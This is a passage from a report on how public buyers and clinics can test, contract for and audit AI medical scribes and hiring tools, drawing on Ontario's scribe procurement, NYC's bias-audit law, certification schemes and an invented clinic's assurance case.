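Giving accuracy more points would have been less effective than setting a minimum score for it. With a pass mark of 70 percent, a vendor that scores zero for accuracy is certain to fail only if accuracy carries more than 30 percent of the points, whereas a minimum score would rule that vendor out at any weight.

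### What two notes can show

Two recordings can expose a bad scribe, but they are far too few to show that a scribe is good. If both notes are free of errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate, by the formula for a clean test, is

1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.78

The scribe could therefore still make errors in as many as 78 percent of its notes. A scribe that names the wrong drug in 1 note in 50 would get the drugs right in both notes 96 percent of the time.

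The failures are more informative. Of the 20 scribes, 12 named the wrong drug in at least one of their two notes. If every scribe had the same chance of making this error in each note, that chance would be about 37 percent. The rate in ordinary visits is probably much lower, because every vendor had the same two recordings and one difficult drug name could have caused most of the errors. Still, the result was a good reason to test those 12 scribes on more recordings before approving them.

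The vendors worked offline, so they could have run each recording several times and sent the best note, or corrected the note by hand. The number of serious errors suggests that most did neither, or did not read what they sent. They would have had a stronger reason to do both if approval had depended on accuracy.

### The replies to the audit

Supply Ontario rejected the advice to give security, bias and accuracy more weight, arguing that the combined weight of the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria was appropriate. A mandatory requirement can be stricter than even a heavily weighted criterion, because failing it disqualifies a vendor, but in this purchase vendors satisfied the mandatory requirements by attesting that they met them.

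Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, which matters more than the weights. It said this was to emphasise security and privacy controls and did not mention accuracy, so a vendor might still win approval with a scribe that fails the accuracy test. It also agreed to require the results of bias tests and to "consider" live demonstrations.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, pointed out that the errors arose in testing and not in real use, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*. He added that doctors make the final decisions and that scribes save them about five hours of clerical work a week. The audit reports no harm to patients from scribes' notes. However, a test before purchase is meant to predict what will happen in use, and these vendors knew they were being tested and could prepare their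 notes unobserved.

Clinicians' review is a safeguard, but nobody in Ontario had measured how many errors it catches. OntarioMD tells doctors in its guidelines to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm they had. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended requiring this confirmation, although a busy doctor could still click "reviewed" without reading the note. Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether the requirement is feasible.

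Physicians have also defended the scribes. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician, says that the tests date from 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. That is plausible, but without a new test a doctor cannot tell which of the 20 products have improved. Another physician in the article, Nihal Haque, finds his scribe highly accurate, though he once had to correct a note saying that a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink.

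### What other public buyers ask for

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards, and M-25-22 applies those requirements to purchasing. Together they call for documents and test results, but leave each agency to decide what results are good enough.

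The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts, has been drafting a standard clause for AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have gone into all its contracts for AI capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) reports that this draft covered performance standards and change management and would have overridden sellers' own terms. After industry objected, GSA published a revised draft in June 2026 about safeguarding government data that a language model processes.

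The June draft bars vendors from using government data to train models and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to a summary by PubKGroup. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's duties also reach companies further down the supply chain, such as the developer of the underlying model. Covering those companies would be useful in a scribe contract too. But the main duties concern how data is handled, so a vendor could fulfil them and still supply an inaccurate product.

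Contractors still found the June draft burdensome. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the clause and relax obligations it considers unworkable for developers of openly available models. Comments closed on August 3, and GSA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out a process for public bodies that buy AI. The process runs from defining the problem, through evaluating the vendor and the product, to monitoring the contract. A buyer that follows it would examine the product as well as the paperwork, but has to choose its own tests and pass marks.

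England has the most detailed rules for scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario cited them as an example because, in April 2025, NHS England told health service organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published in July by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has since undercut that rule by explaining that a scribe that only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review is not a medical device.

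Class I registration obliged manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, but it was never a test of accuracy, since outside certification starts only at the next class up. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* warns that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals. The rule depends heavily on what the vendor claims. In one of the MHRA's examples, an ordinary scribe becomes a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

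NHS England also runs a registry of scribe suppliers, which had 30 entries in October 2026 according to its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026) lists what suppliers have to file, including a signed declaration, evidence of benefit such as case studies, the supplier's own account of its model's accuracy, and recorded demonstrations of up to three minutes each. Officials check that the submission is complete, but they do not run the scribes on recordings of their own.

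NHS England says openly that all assurance rests with the local organisation, but readers can still take the list as a guarantee. In PharmiWeb's *Healthcare leaders welcome new national registry for AI note taking tools* (2026), the policy director of the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations, calls the registry self-certified and then says that leaders "can be sure" the tools comply with clinical safety and data standards.

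The advice to local buyers is better. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to seek evidence of error and omission rates, define their own accuracy metrics, collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and then compare the performance they observe with what the supplier reported. The guidance gives 99.9 percent as an example target for system availability, but no example of an acceptable error rate.

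| Rules | Documents or test results? | Who sets the pass mark for accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario's scribe purchase | Both, but only two test notes per vendor | Nobody |
| OMB memoranda | Both | Each agency |
| GSA's June 2026 draft clause | Documents, mainly about data | Nobody |
| IEEE 3119 | Both | The buyer |
| NHS England's registry | Documents, including the supplier's own figures | Nobody |
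| NHS England's guidance for buyers | Both | The local organisation |

### Contract terms that make behaviour count

A clinic or hospital could correct most of Ontario's mistakes in its tender and contract, once a lawyer has fitted the wording to local law. The most important change is a minimum score for behaviour that no other score can offset:

> The Buyer will reject any scribe that names the wrong drug in more than 1 of 473 test notes, whatever the bid scores on other criteria.

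The odd number comes from the statistics. Suppose the buyer wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a scribe that names the wrong drug in 1 of every 100 notes. Several combinations of sample size and permitted errors meet that limit, but they differ in how often they reject a good scribe. The last column assumes one reviewer spends ten minutes on each note.

| Notes checked | Wrong drugs allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Reviewer's hours |
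|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 74% | 50 |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 92% | 79 |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 97% | 105 |

A test that allows no errors takes the least time, but it would reject about a quarter of the scribes with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000. Allowing one error takes 29 more hours per vendor and seems a reasonable compromise.

A minimum can also be too strict. If Supply Ontario had rejected every vendor whose two notes contained any inaccuracy, it would have approved none. Doctors might then have turned to unchecked products. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool belonging to a former employee of an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. A buyer should therefore set the minimum for the most harmful errors, such as wrong drugs, and let vendors that fail fix their products and retest them on new recordings.

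Supply Ontario was right to give every vendor the same recordings, because differences between the notes then came from the scribes and not from the visits. But once a vendor has a recording, it can adjust its product to it. The buyer should keep control of the test cases:

> The Buyer will select the test recordings and will not disclose them to any vendor before or after the test.

The recordings should resemble visits to the buyer's own clinics. Real visits are best if patients consent, and actors can re-enact them if not. The buyer should replace some recordings each year in case they leak.

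Keeping the recordings secret requires the buyer to run the test itself, which also prevents vendors from choosing or editing the notes:

> The Buyer's staff will play each recording once through an ordinary customer account and will keep the first note that the scribe produces.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended a live demonstration, which would stop vendors from secretly altering notes. But if the demonstration covers only one or two conversations, it estimates the error rate no better than Ontario's test did.

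Even a good central test may not match the buyer's own patients, so the contract should allow for local validation:

> In the first eight weeks, the Buyer will compare 100 notes from its own visits with the recordings. If four or more notes name the wrong drug, the Buyer may end the contract without charge.

A scribe with a true rate of 1 in 100 would fail this check less than 2 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 5 in 100 would fail about three times in four. With monthly checks, the scribe with a rate of 1 in 100 would fail at least once in about one year in five. If a scribe fails in a later month, the buyer should therefore check a larger sample before cancelling the contract. The vendor also has to keep the sampled recordings, with patients' consent, until the buyer has checked them.

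All these results apply to one version of the product, so the contract should name it:

> Schedule A lists the software version, language model and settings that passed the test. The Vendor will give 30 days' notice before changing any of them, or will pass on its own supplier's notice within two working days.

A small vendor often cannot promise more, because it does not control its supplier's timetable. The buyer can still insist on a new test:

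> The Buyer may test any changed version on its own recordings. The Vendor will keep the previous version in service until the new one passes, unless its supplier has withdrawn that version.

Retesting can cost less than the original test. The buyer can run the same recordings through both versions, have software list the notes in which the drugs differ, and send only those to a reviewer. The list would omit errors that both versions make, but the reviewers found those in the original test. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders, similarly advises that contracts provide rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the AI model is updated.

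One clinic may see a particular fault only once, while the vendor can see it across hundreds of customers. A duty to report incidents gives every customer the benefit of that view:

> Within 72 hours of confirming a fault that put a wrong drug in any customer's notes, the Vendor will tell the Buyer what happened and which versions have the fault.

The 72 hours match GSA's draft rule for incidents. Any financial penalty should be for failing to report a fault, so that careful monitoring does not cost the vendor money.

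The buyer also needs to be able to check the vendor's own figures:

> Once a year, and after any serious incident, the Buyer or its assessor may inspect the Vendor's test results, its definitions of errors and its instructions to reviewers.

Supply Ontario now requires a yearly outside security report in all its scribe contracts. The report is useful but does not cover the accuracy of the notes.

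Finally, a buyer that finds a serious fault has little influence if it cannot leave:

> If the scribe fails a retest and the Vendor does not correct the fault within 30 days, the Buyer may end the contract without charge and take its notes and templates in a usable format.

The 30 days are fair to the vendor because a drug-name error may be easy to fix. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA's June draft also gives contractors written notice and a chance to correct a problem before the government terminates a contract for cause.

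### Sharing the cost

Few clinics could do all this alone. Checking 473 notes from each of three vendors would take one reviewer almost 240 hours, and more if a second reviewer checked the same notes. A clinic with four doctors would probably skip the test and trust the certificate. Such a clinic would also have little power to change a vendor's standard contract.

A central buyer can test vendors on behalf of many clinics. Reviewing 473 notes from each of 20 vendors would take one person about nine and a half months, which is less than ten minutes per clinician if 10,000 clinicians use the results. Each clinic would then need only a small local check. Reviewing 50 notes takes about eight hours, and if the scribe named the wrong drug in 1 local note in 20, the clinic would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one such error.

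*Scaling Up* (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026) describes a similar Canadian programme, in which Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organisation, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a funded one-year scribe licence. A national advisory group set the requirements and took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations so that each province did not have to repeat the work. Most regions then let clinicians choose any qualified vendor.

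More than 10,000 clinicians registered within two weeks. In an independent evaluation, about 90 percent rated the scribe as valuable and roughly three-quarters reported saving time, so a slow or very demanding purchasing process could keep clinicians from a useful tool. However, the C.D. Howe Institute's account gives no error rate for any of the scribes, and clinicians' satisfaction does not measure accuracy.

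Vendors would benefit from shared testing too. Canada has 13 provincial and territorial purchasing processes, and a small company may not be able to afford a separate test for each. If the provinces all accepted the same test result, they could ask for a larger test and still reduce vendors' total costs.

The disadvantage of a central test is that everyone who relies on it shares its mistakes. Ontario's doctors could not know that most of the approved scribes had named the wrong drug in testing, because they saw only a list of approved vendors, not the results. A central buyer should publish the version tested, the test date, the number of notes checked and the number of errors of each kind for each product. A clinic that treats many patients on high-risk drugs could then set a stricter error limit than the central buyer did. Publishing these numbers to clinics matters more than whether the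 buyer tests the products itself or hires an independent laboratory.

Supply Ontario will soon be able to do this on a larger scale, because its next major health purchase is a province-wide medical record system for primary care. The doctors writing in Healthy Debate want it to apply the lessons of the scribe purchase before that procurement begins. A clinic can replace a bad scribe within weeks, but once a province has moved millions of patients' records into one system, its right to leave will be much less useful, so testing before purchase will matter more.

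## Audits and certificates that test the system

A clinic too small to run its own tests may have to rely on an auditor. The auditor may read a vendor's policies, check its records or run its software, but only running the software gives a new measurement of how often it fails.

### Three kinds of audit

In a governance audit, the auditor reads documents and interviews staff, then reports whether the roles and rules that a framework calls for exist. A clinic can learn from the report that someone at the scribe vendor is responsible for handling drug errors, but not how many of these errors the scribe makes.

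In a controls audit, the auditor samples the vendor's records to check whether staff followed the procedures. Suppose a vendor promises to test every release but skips the test for four of its 40 releases in a year. An auditor who checks ten releases at random has a 30 percent chance of missing all four skipped tests, while one who checks 25 has a 1.5 percent chance. If the records are complete, the clinic can put more trust in the error rate the vendor reports, because the vendor probably ran the tests behind it, though those tests may have been too easy. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit combines governance and controls auditing.

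In a technical audit, the auditor gives the system inputs and examines the outputs. The result is a failure rate for one version on one kind of case. It does not cover the next version, so a clinic using the system would also want a controls audit of how the vendor tests its updates. One audit can combine different kinds of assessment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria for auditing hiring software, which cover a statistical test for bias, the organisation's governance and its risk assessment.

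### What a technical audit needs

The auditor needs access to the version that customers use, with the same settings, because a vendor could otherwise submit a slower and more careful model than the one it sells. The vendor must not have seen the test cases. Somebody has to set the pass mark before the test, or the vendor can call any result satisfactory.

Failures have to be public because a vendor can otherwise repeat a test until its product passes. The purchasing test uses 473 notes and permits one error. A scribe that names the wrong drug in 1 of every 100 notes has a 5 percent chance of passing. If its vendor can commission five such tests on different notes and show customers only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 23 percent.

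An auditor's pay should not depend on the result. The best evidence for this is a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much the payment alone mattered.

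### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required technical audits of automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

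The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by that of the group with the highest share. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not require results by age or disability, two of the three grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

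New York's Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 does not stop an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 from using the tool. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it, or how the auditor gets access to the algorithm.

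Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, with 11 employers publishing both.

These figures do not show what share of employers broke the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The law does not cover a tool if at least one other criterion counts at least as much as the tool's score and the score does not overrule a human decision. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only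 to applicants.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners and found further reasons. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor usually runs the software, and the employer's auditor has no right to inspect it.

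### Missing audits and missing data

Of the 386 impact ratios that *Null Compliance* collected from published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. These audits may not be representative, since auditors interviewed for the study by Groves and colleagues said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers may withhold audits because a bad ratio is useful evidence for anyone who sues them. The penalty for failing to publish is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

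Selective publication can make a market look far better than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all tools have a ratio below 0.8, and that employers publish 10 percent of the favourable audits and 1 percent of the unfavourable ones. About 91 percent of the published audits would then be favourable.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, all that could be found in more than a year of searching. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This higher figure is compatible with the earlier result, because each audit contains many ratios. The 13 different reports in *Null Compliance* had about 30 ratios each, and if every ratio had a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would include at least one ratio that low. A low ratio for a single small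 group may also be due to chance.

A more serious problem is what went into the calculations. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several cases the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

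s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. When the researchers applied this extreme assumption to the published audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent. The second assumption is more realistic, though people who decline to give their race may differ from those who give it.

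Some audits measured little of the tool's effect on real applicants. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so such a test would find no bias in any tool. The law also lets an employer post an audit based on data pooled from other employers, even if little or none of the data is its own. Employers set their own cut-off scores, so the pooled ratio may not reflect the tool's effect on their applicants.

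One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything.

### What the comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's summary, the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

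The comptroller attributed the gap to the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, which include training its staff, routing complaints properly and, where appropriate, asking for demonstrations of the tools, which would at least let inspectors see the software run. The 17 potential problems concerned compliance with the audit rules, so they don't show how many tools were biased.

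When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC.

New York's experience suggests that requiring audits is not enough. More than three years after the law took effect, nobody can tell from the published audits whether it has reduced discrimination. That is only weak evidence against technical audits in general, because the law left out most of what makes them useful. It sets no pass mark, and employers can often avoid publishing a bad result.

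### Certificates and programmes that include tests

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that combines certification with regular testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. An outside auditor checks the developer's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, produce harmful output or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, and the agent is tested again at least every quarter, which suits a product that changes often. A buyer should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

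The link with insurance could eventually produce the outcome data that other schemes lack, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find out which test results predict insurance claims. Collecting that data would take many insured agents and some years of claims. However, a company that earns money from certificates also has a reason to issue many of them.

AILuminate is a benchmark for chatbots that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024. It does not lead to a certificate. The first version used 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and other AI models judged the responses. MLCommons publishes a grade for each system, from "poor" to "excellent". Most grades compare a system with reference models, so a "good" system gives unsafe responses about as often as the reference models do. Only "excellent"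 has a fixed limit, of fewer than 1 unsafe response in 1,000. MLCommons tests particular versions of a system, so a buyer has to check that the grade belongs to the version on sale.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested finished products. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and the government's digital regulator paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 testing firms. Each pair chose its own risks and measures, which made the tests relevant to the product but hard to compare. The public case studies mainly describe how to test. The pilot ran for a single round, and the organisers then set up a permanent testing "sandbox".

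NIST's ARIA programme, launched in 2024, comes closest to testing AI systems in ordinary use. Its pilot had three levels: testers checked what each application could do, then attacked it, and finally ran field tests in which people used it as they normally would. Field tests could reveal that clinicians overlook an AI scribe's mistakes, which testing the software alone cannot. NIST ran the pilot to develop measurement methods and did not certify any of the applications.

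None of the four appears to have published evidence that systems with better results cause less harm in use. But they give a buyer more information about behaviour than a management-system certificate does, because they involve running the system.

### NIST's evaluation platform

In July 2026 NIST started a programme that may suit buyers better, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral place to test models on data their developers have never seen. An organisation can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST will run leading models on it. Developers can submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same cases. Both groups take part voluntarily.

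NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, in which models classify measurements from quantum devices (641 cases), check whether software has read stretches of the human genome correctly (10,000 cases) and spot emergencies in video images (3,000 cases). None of them involves medical notes. NIST posts every submitted system's results with the developer's name, so a developer cannot hide a bad result after entering, though it can choose not to enter if it expects one.

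Testing was due to begin in August. The early results show why a published score needs a point of comparison. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists one example, an openly available model from autumn 2025. On the genome test, its average error rate was 0.56, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.57. This rate averages the share of correct readings that the model rejects and the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, so the model did slightly worse than chance. A buyer told only that it had "completed NIST's evaluation" would be misled about how well it performed.

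NIST warns in its *FAQs* that nobody should present a result as its endorsement or expect a model to do equally well on new tasks. NIST sets no pass marks. It plans to expand from a handful of tests to hundreds. A hospital network could propose a test of AI scribes on its own recordings, and NIST would treat the data as controlled information. But the programme will take very few new tests in its first phase. It is also designed to test models, whereas a clinic buys a model together with a microphone, a note template and a vendor's instructions.

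### A scorecard of ten instruments

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares ten governance instruments, including the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the safety benchmark HELM Safety, and rates each "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. It concludes that existing instruments are good at checking processes but that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

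The scoring works poorly as a measurement. The paper refers to eight dimensions, but its table has seven. It also says that every score has a confidence level but gives none, and it leaves the reasons for the scores to a separate annex. Some ratings seem inconsistent with the text. The paper calls evidence of outcomes "absent" from these frameworks, yet it rates eight of the ten "partial" for impact. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 "none" for market signalling, although companies such as Workday and Net Health advertise their certificates to customers.

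The choice of dimensions matters even more. If "strong" counts as 2 points and "partial" as 1 (the paper gives no totals), the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for consumers, comes first with 11 points out of 14. HELM Safety, the only one of the ten that consists of testing models, ties for last with 5. It loses points on dimensions such as market signalling and public legitimacy. Those are reasonable goals for a certification scheme, which is what the paper argues for, but a clinic that wants to know how often a system fails would rank the instruments differently. The comparison is useful for seeing what each instrument covers, but it contains no data on whether a higher rating goes with better behaviour.

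### The auditors under the White House accord

Six of the largest AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. They have also agreed to set up internal safety teams.

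The audits may not cover how the models behave. The next standards, due by January 31, 2027, are minimum standards for internal controls, which suggests that the audits will examine governance and controls. The companies will have to choose their auditors a month before those standards exist. An auditor could still ask to run tests, and outsiders have already examined evidence on behaviour, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October. But unless the standards require tests and publication of the results, a clean audit under the accord would be evidence about the company rather than about how its models behave.

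Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that in June 2026 Connecticut created a pilot programme for independent organisations that will assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance goals. The assessments explicitly cover the system, and the state, not the developer, sets the goals.

### Training for the test

The usual objection to certificates based on tests is that vendors will tailor their systems to the tests. If a scribe vendor knows which 40 drug names the test includes, it can add them to a special list and pass, while the scribe still confuses hundreds of others. Vendors have more reason to do this as more buyers rely on the certificate.

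Preparing for a test can be useful. If a vendor expects questions about drugs with similar names and improves how its scribe handles all such names, the test has achieved its purpose. Preparation becomes a problem when the system improves only on the test cases. Testers can make that harder by keeping the cases secret, as MLCommons and NIST do. MLCommons also provides separate practice prompts so that developers know what to expect.

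Secret cases can still leak, especially if a vendor receives the recordings through its own service. Replacing some of them every year limits the damage and helps detect a leak. Suppose a scribe makes no errors on 500 old recordings and ten on 500 equally difficult new ones. If the scribe were equally good at both, the chance that all ten errors would fall among the new recordings would be (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. The tester can then publish the old recordings so that outsiders can judge whether the test was fair.

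Neither method helps if the test omits something that matters in the clinic, or if the scribe changes after the test. Catching these problems requires monitoring the scribe in use. NIST now favours continuous checks for security too. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, which extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of continually monitoring and updating AI systems. The practical case for monitoring scribes is simpler, because a vendor can train for a known set of recordings but can prepare for next month's patients only by making the scribe better.

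## Assurance cases that connect claims to evidence

A clinic choosing an AI scribe may have a vendor's certificate, a test report from a central buyer, a few hundred checked notes of its own and a contract that names the software version, but someone still has to work out what these show together. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the subject is safety.

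*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries have since adopted the method, including aerospace, car making and, more recently, health care. England's health service requires safety cases for health software from both the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys it.

Regulators who rely on safety cases set a goal and leave the operator to argue that it has met the goal. This gives the operator much the same freedom as the NIST framework does, but the operator has to state its limit openly and defend it to somebody who may disagree.

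### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this scribe recognises the 300 drugs that our clinic prescribes most often". "The scribe is safe" is too vague to test. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, here perhaps a test in which the scribe got all 300 names right. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the people who read out the names had the same range of accents as the clinic's staff and patients. The context is the set of conditions under which the claim should hold, such as the microphones and rooms the clinic uses.

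A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument may fail. For example, if the test used headsets but the clinic uses a phone lying on a desk, the test result may be correct but still support the claim poorly.

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues say a common fault in such diagrams for AI is attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument to connect them. In their example, the claim is that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Readers can see that the system was tested, but not why the tests would justify a claim of "no risk".

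### A case for one clinic's scribe

Suppose that Millbrook Clinic, which is invented along with all its figures, wants to support this claim:

> At Millbrook Clinic, at most 1 signed note in 200 contains a clinically serious error.

A clinician signs a note after reviewing the scribe's draft. An error is clinically serious if it could lead to harmful treatment when another clinician relies on the note. Examples include a wrong drug, a dose ten times too high and a missing allergy. The context limits the claim to adult visits in English, one version of the scribe and the coming year.

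The most direct evidence would be a sample of signed notes that reviewers have checked against the recordings. If reviewers find no serious errors in n notes, the 95 percent upper limit on the serious error rate is about 3/n, so Millbrook needs about 3 / 0.005 = 600 signed notes without a serious error to support the claim. At ten minutes a note, checking them takes 100 hours.

This test needs few assumptions, but a clinic with a good scribe will often fail it. If the true rate is 1.7 in 1,000, about a third of the limit, a sample of 600 notes will contain at least one serious error nearly two-thirds of the time. A clean result also covers only notes that clinicians have already signed, while the claim is about next year's notes. Millbrook therefore breaks the claim into four smaller ones.

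| Supporting claim | Millbrook's evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 2 percent of drafts contain a serious error | Reviewers compared 600 drafts with the recordings and found 6 with a serious error |
| Clinicians miss at most a quarter of these errors | Clinicians missed 17 of 100 errors that a pharmacist had planted in drafts |
| The clinic uses the version that it tested | A log of versions, a contract that names the version, and a new test after any change |
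| The clinic will notice if the rate rises above the limit | A named nurse checks 100 signed notes a month, and a larger sample after any serious error |

(The pharmacist corrects any planted error that a clinician misses before the note enters the patient's record.)

Multiplying the limit for drafts by the limit for missed errors gives the number in the main claim:

0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

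Both figures are 95 percent upper limits. The best estimates are lower, at 1 percent of drafts and 17 percent of errors missed, which multiply to 1.7 in 1,000. Since each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, the calculation supports the main claim with at least 90 percent confidence, slightly less than the 95 percent that a clean direct test would give. Somewhat larger samples would raise the confidence to 95 percent.

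Breaking the claim into parts also shows Millbrook what to fix. If clinicians had missed half of the planted errors, the clinic could have the software highlight every drug and dose for the clinician to confirm, even if the clinic could not get a better language model.

Version control matters for the clinicians' figure as well as for the scribe's. A new language model might make half as many errors, but clinicians might miss them twice as often because they are subtler. The same number of errors would then reach the record, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise that its drafts had improved.

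The monthly check cannot quickly detect a small rise in the rate of serious errors. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, twice the limit, there would be a 63 percent chance of finding a serious error in one month's sample and an 87 percent chance over two months. Even at the estimated rate of 1.7 in 1,000, about one monthly sample in six would contain a serious error by chance, so an error first leads to a larger sample.

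### Looking for defeaters

Millbrook's case looks sound on paper, so the next job is to attack it.

| Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones | Reviewers trace the serious errors they found in drafts and count how many survived into signed notes |
| Clinicians read more carefully because they knew about the test | The pharmacist plants a few errors in ordinary weeks, with the clinicians' general consent but no warning |
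| The reviewers overlooked errors in the 600 drafts | A second reviewer checks a sample, and some drafts contain known errors |
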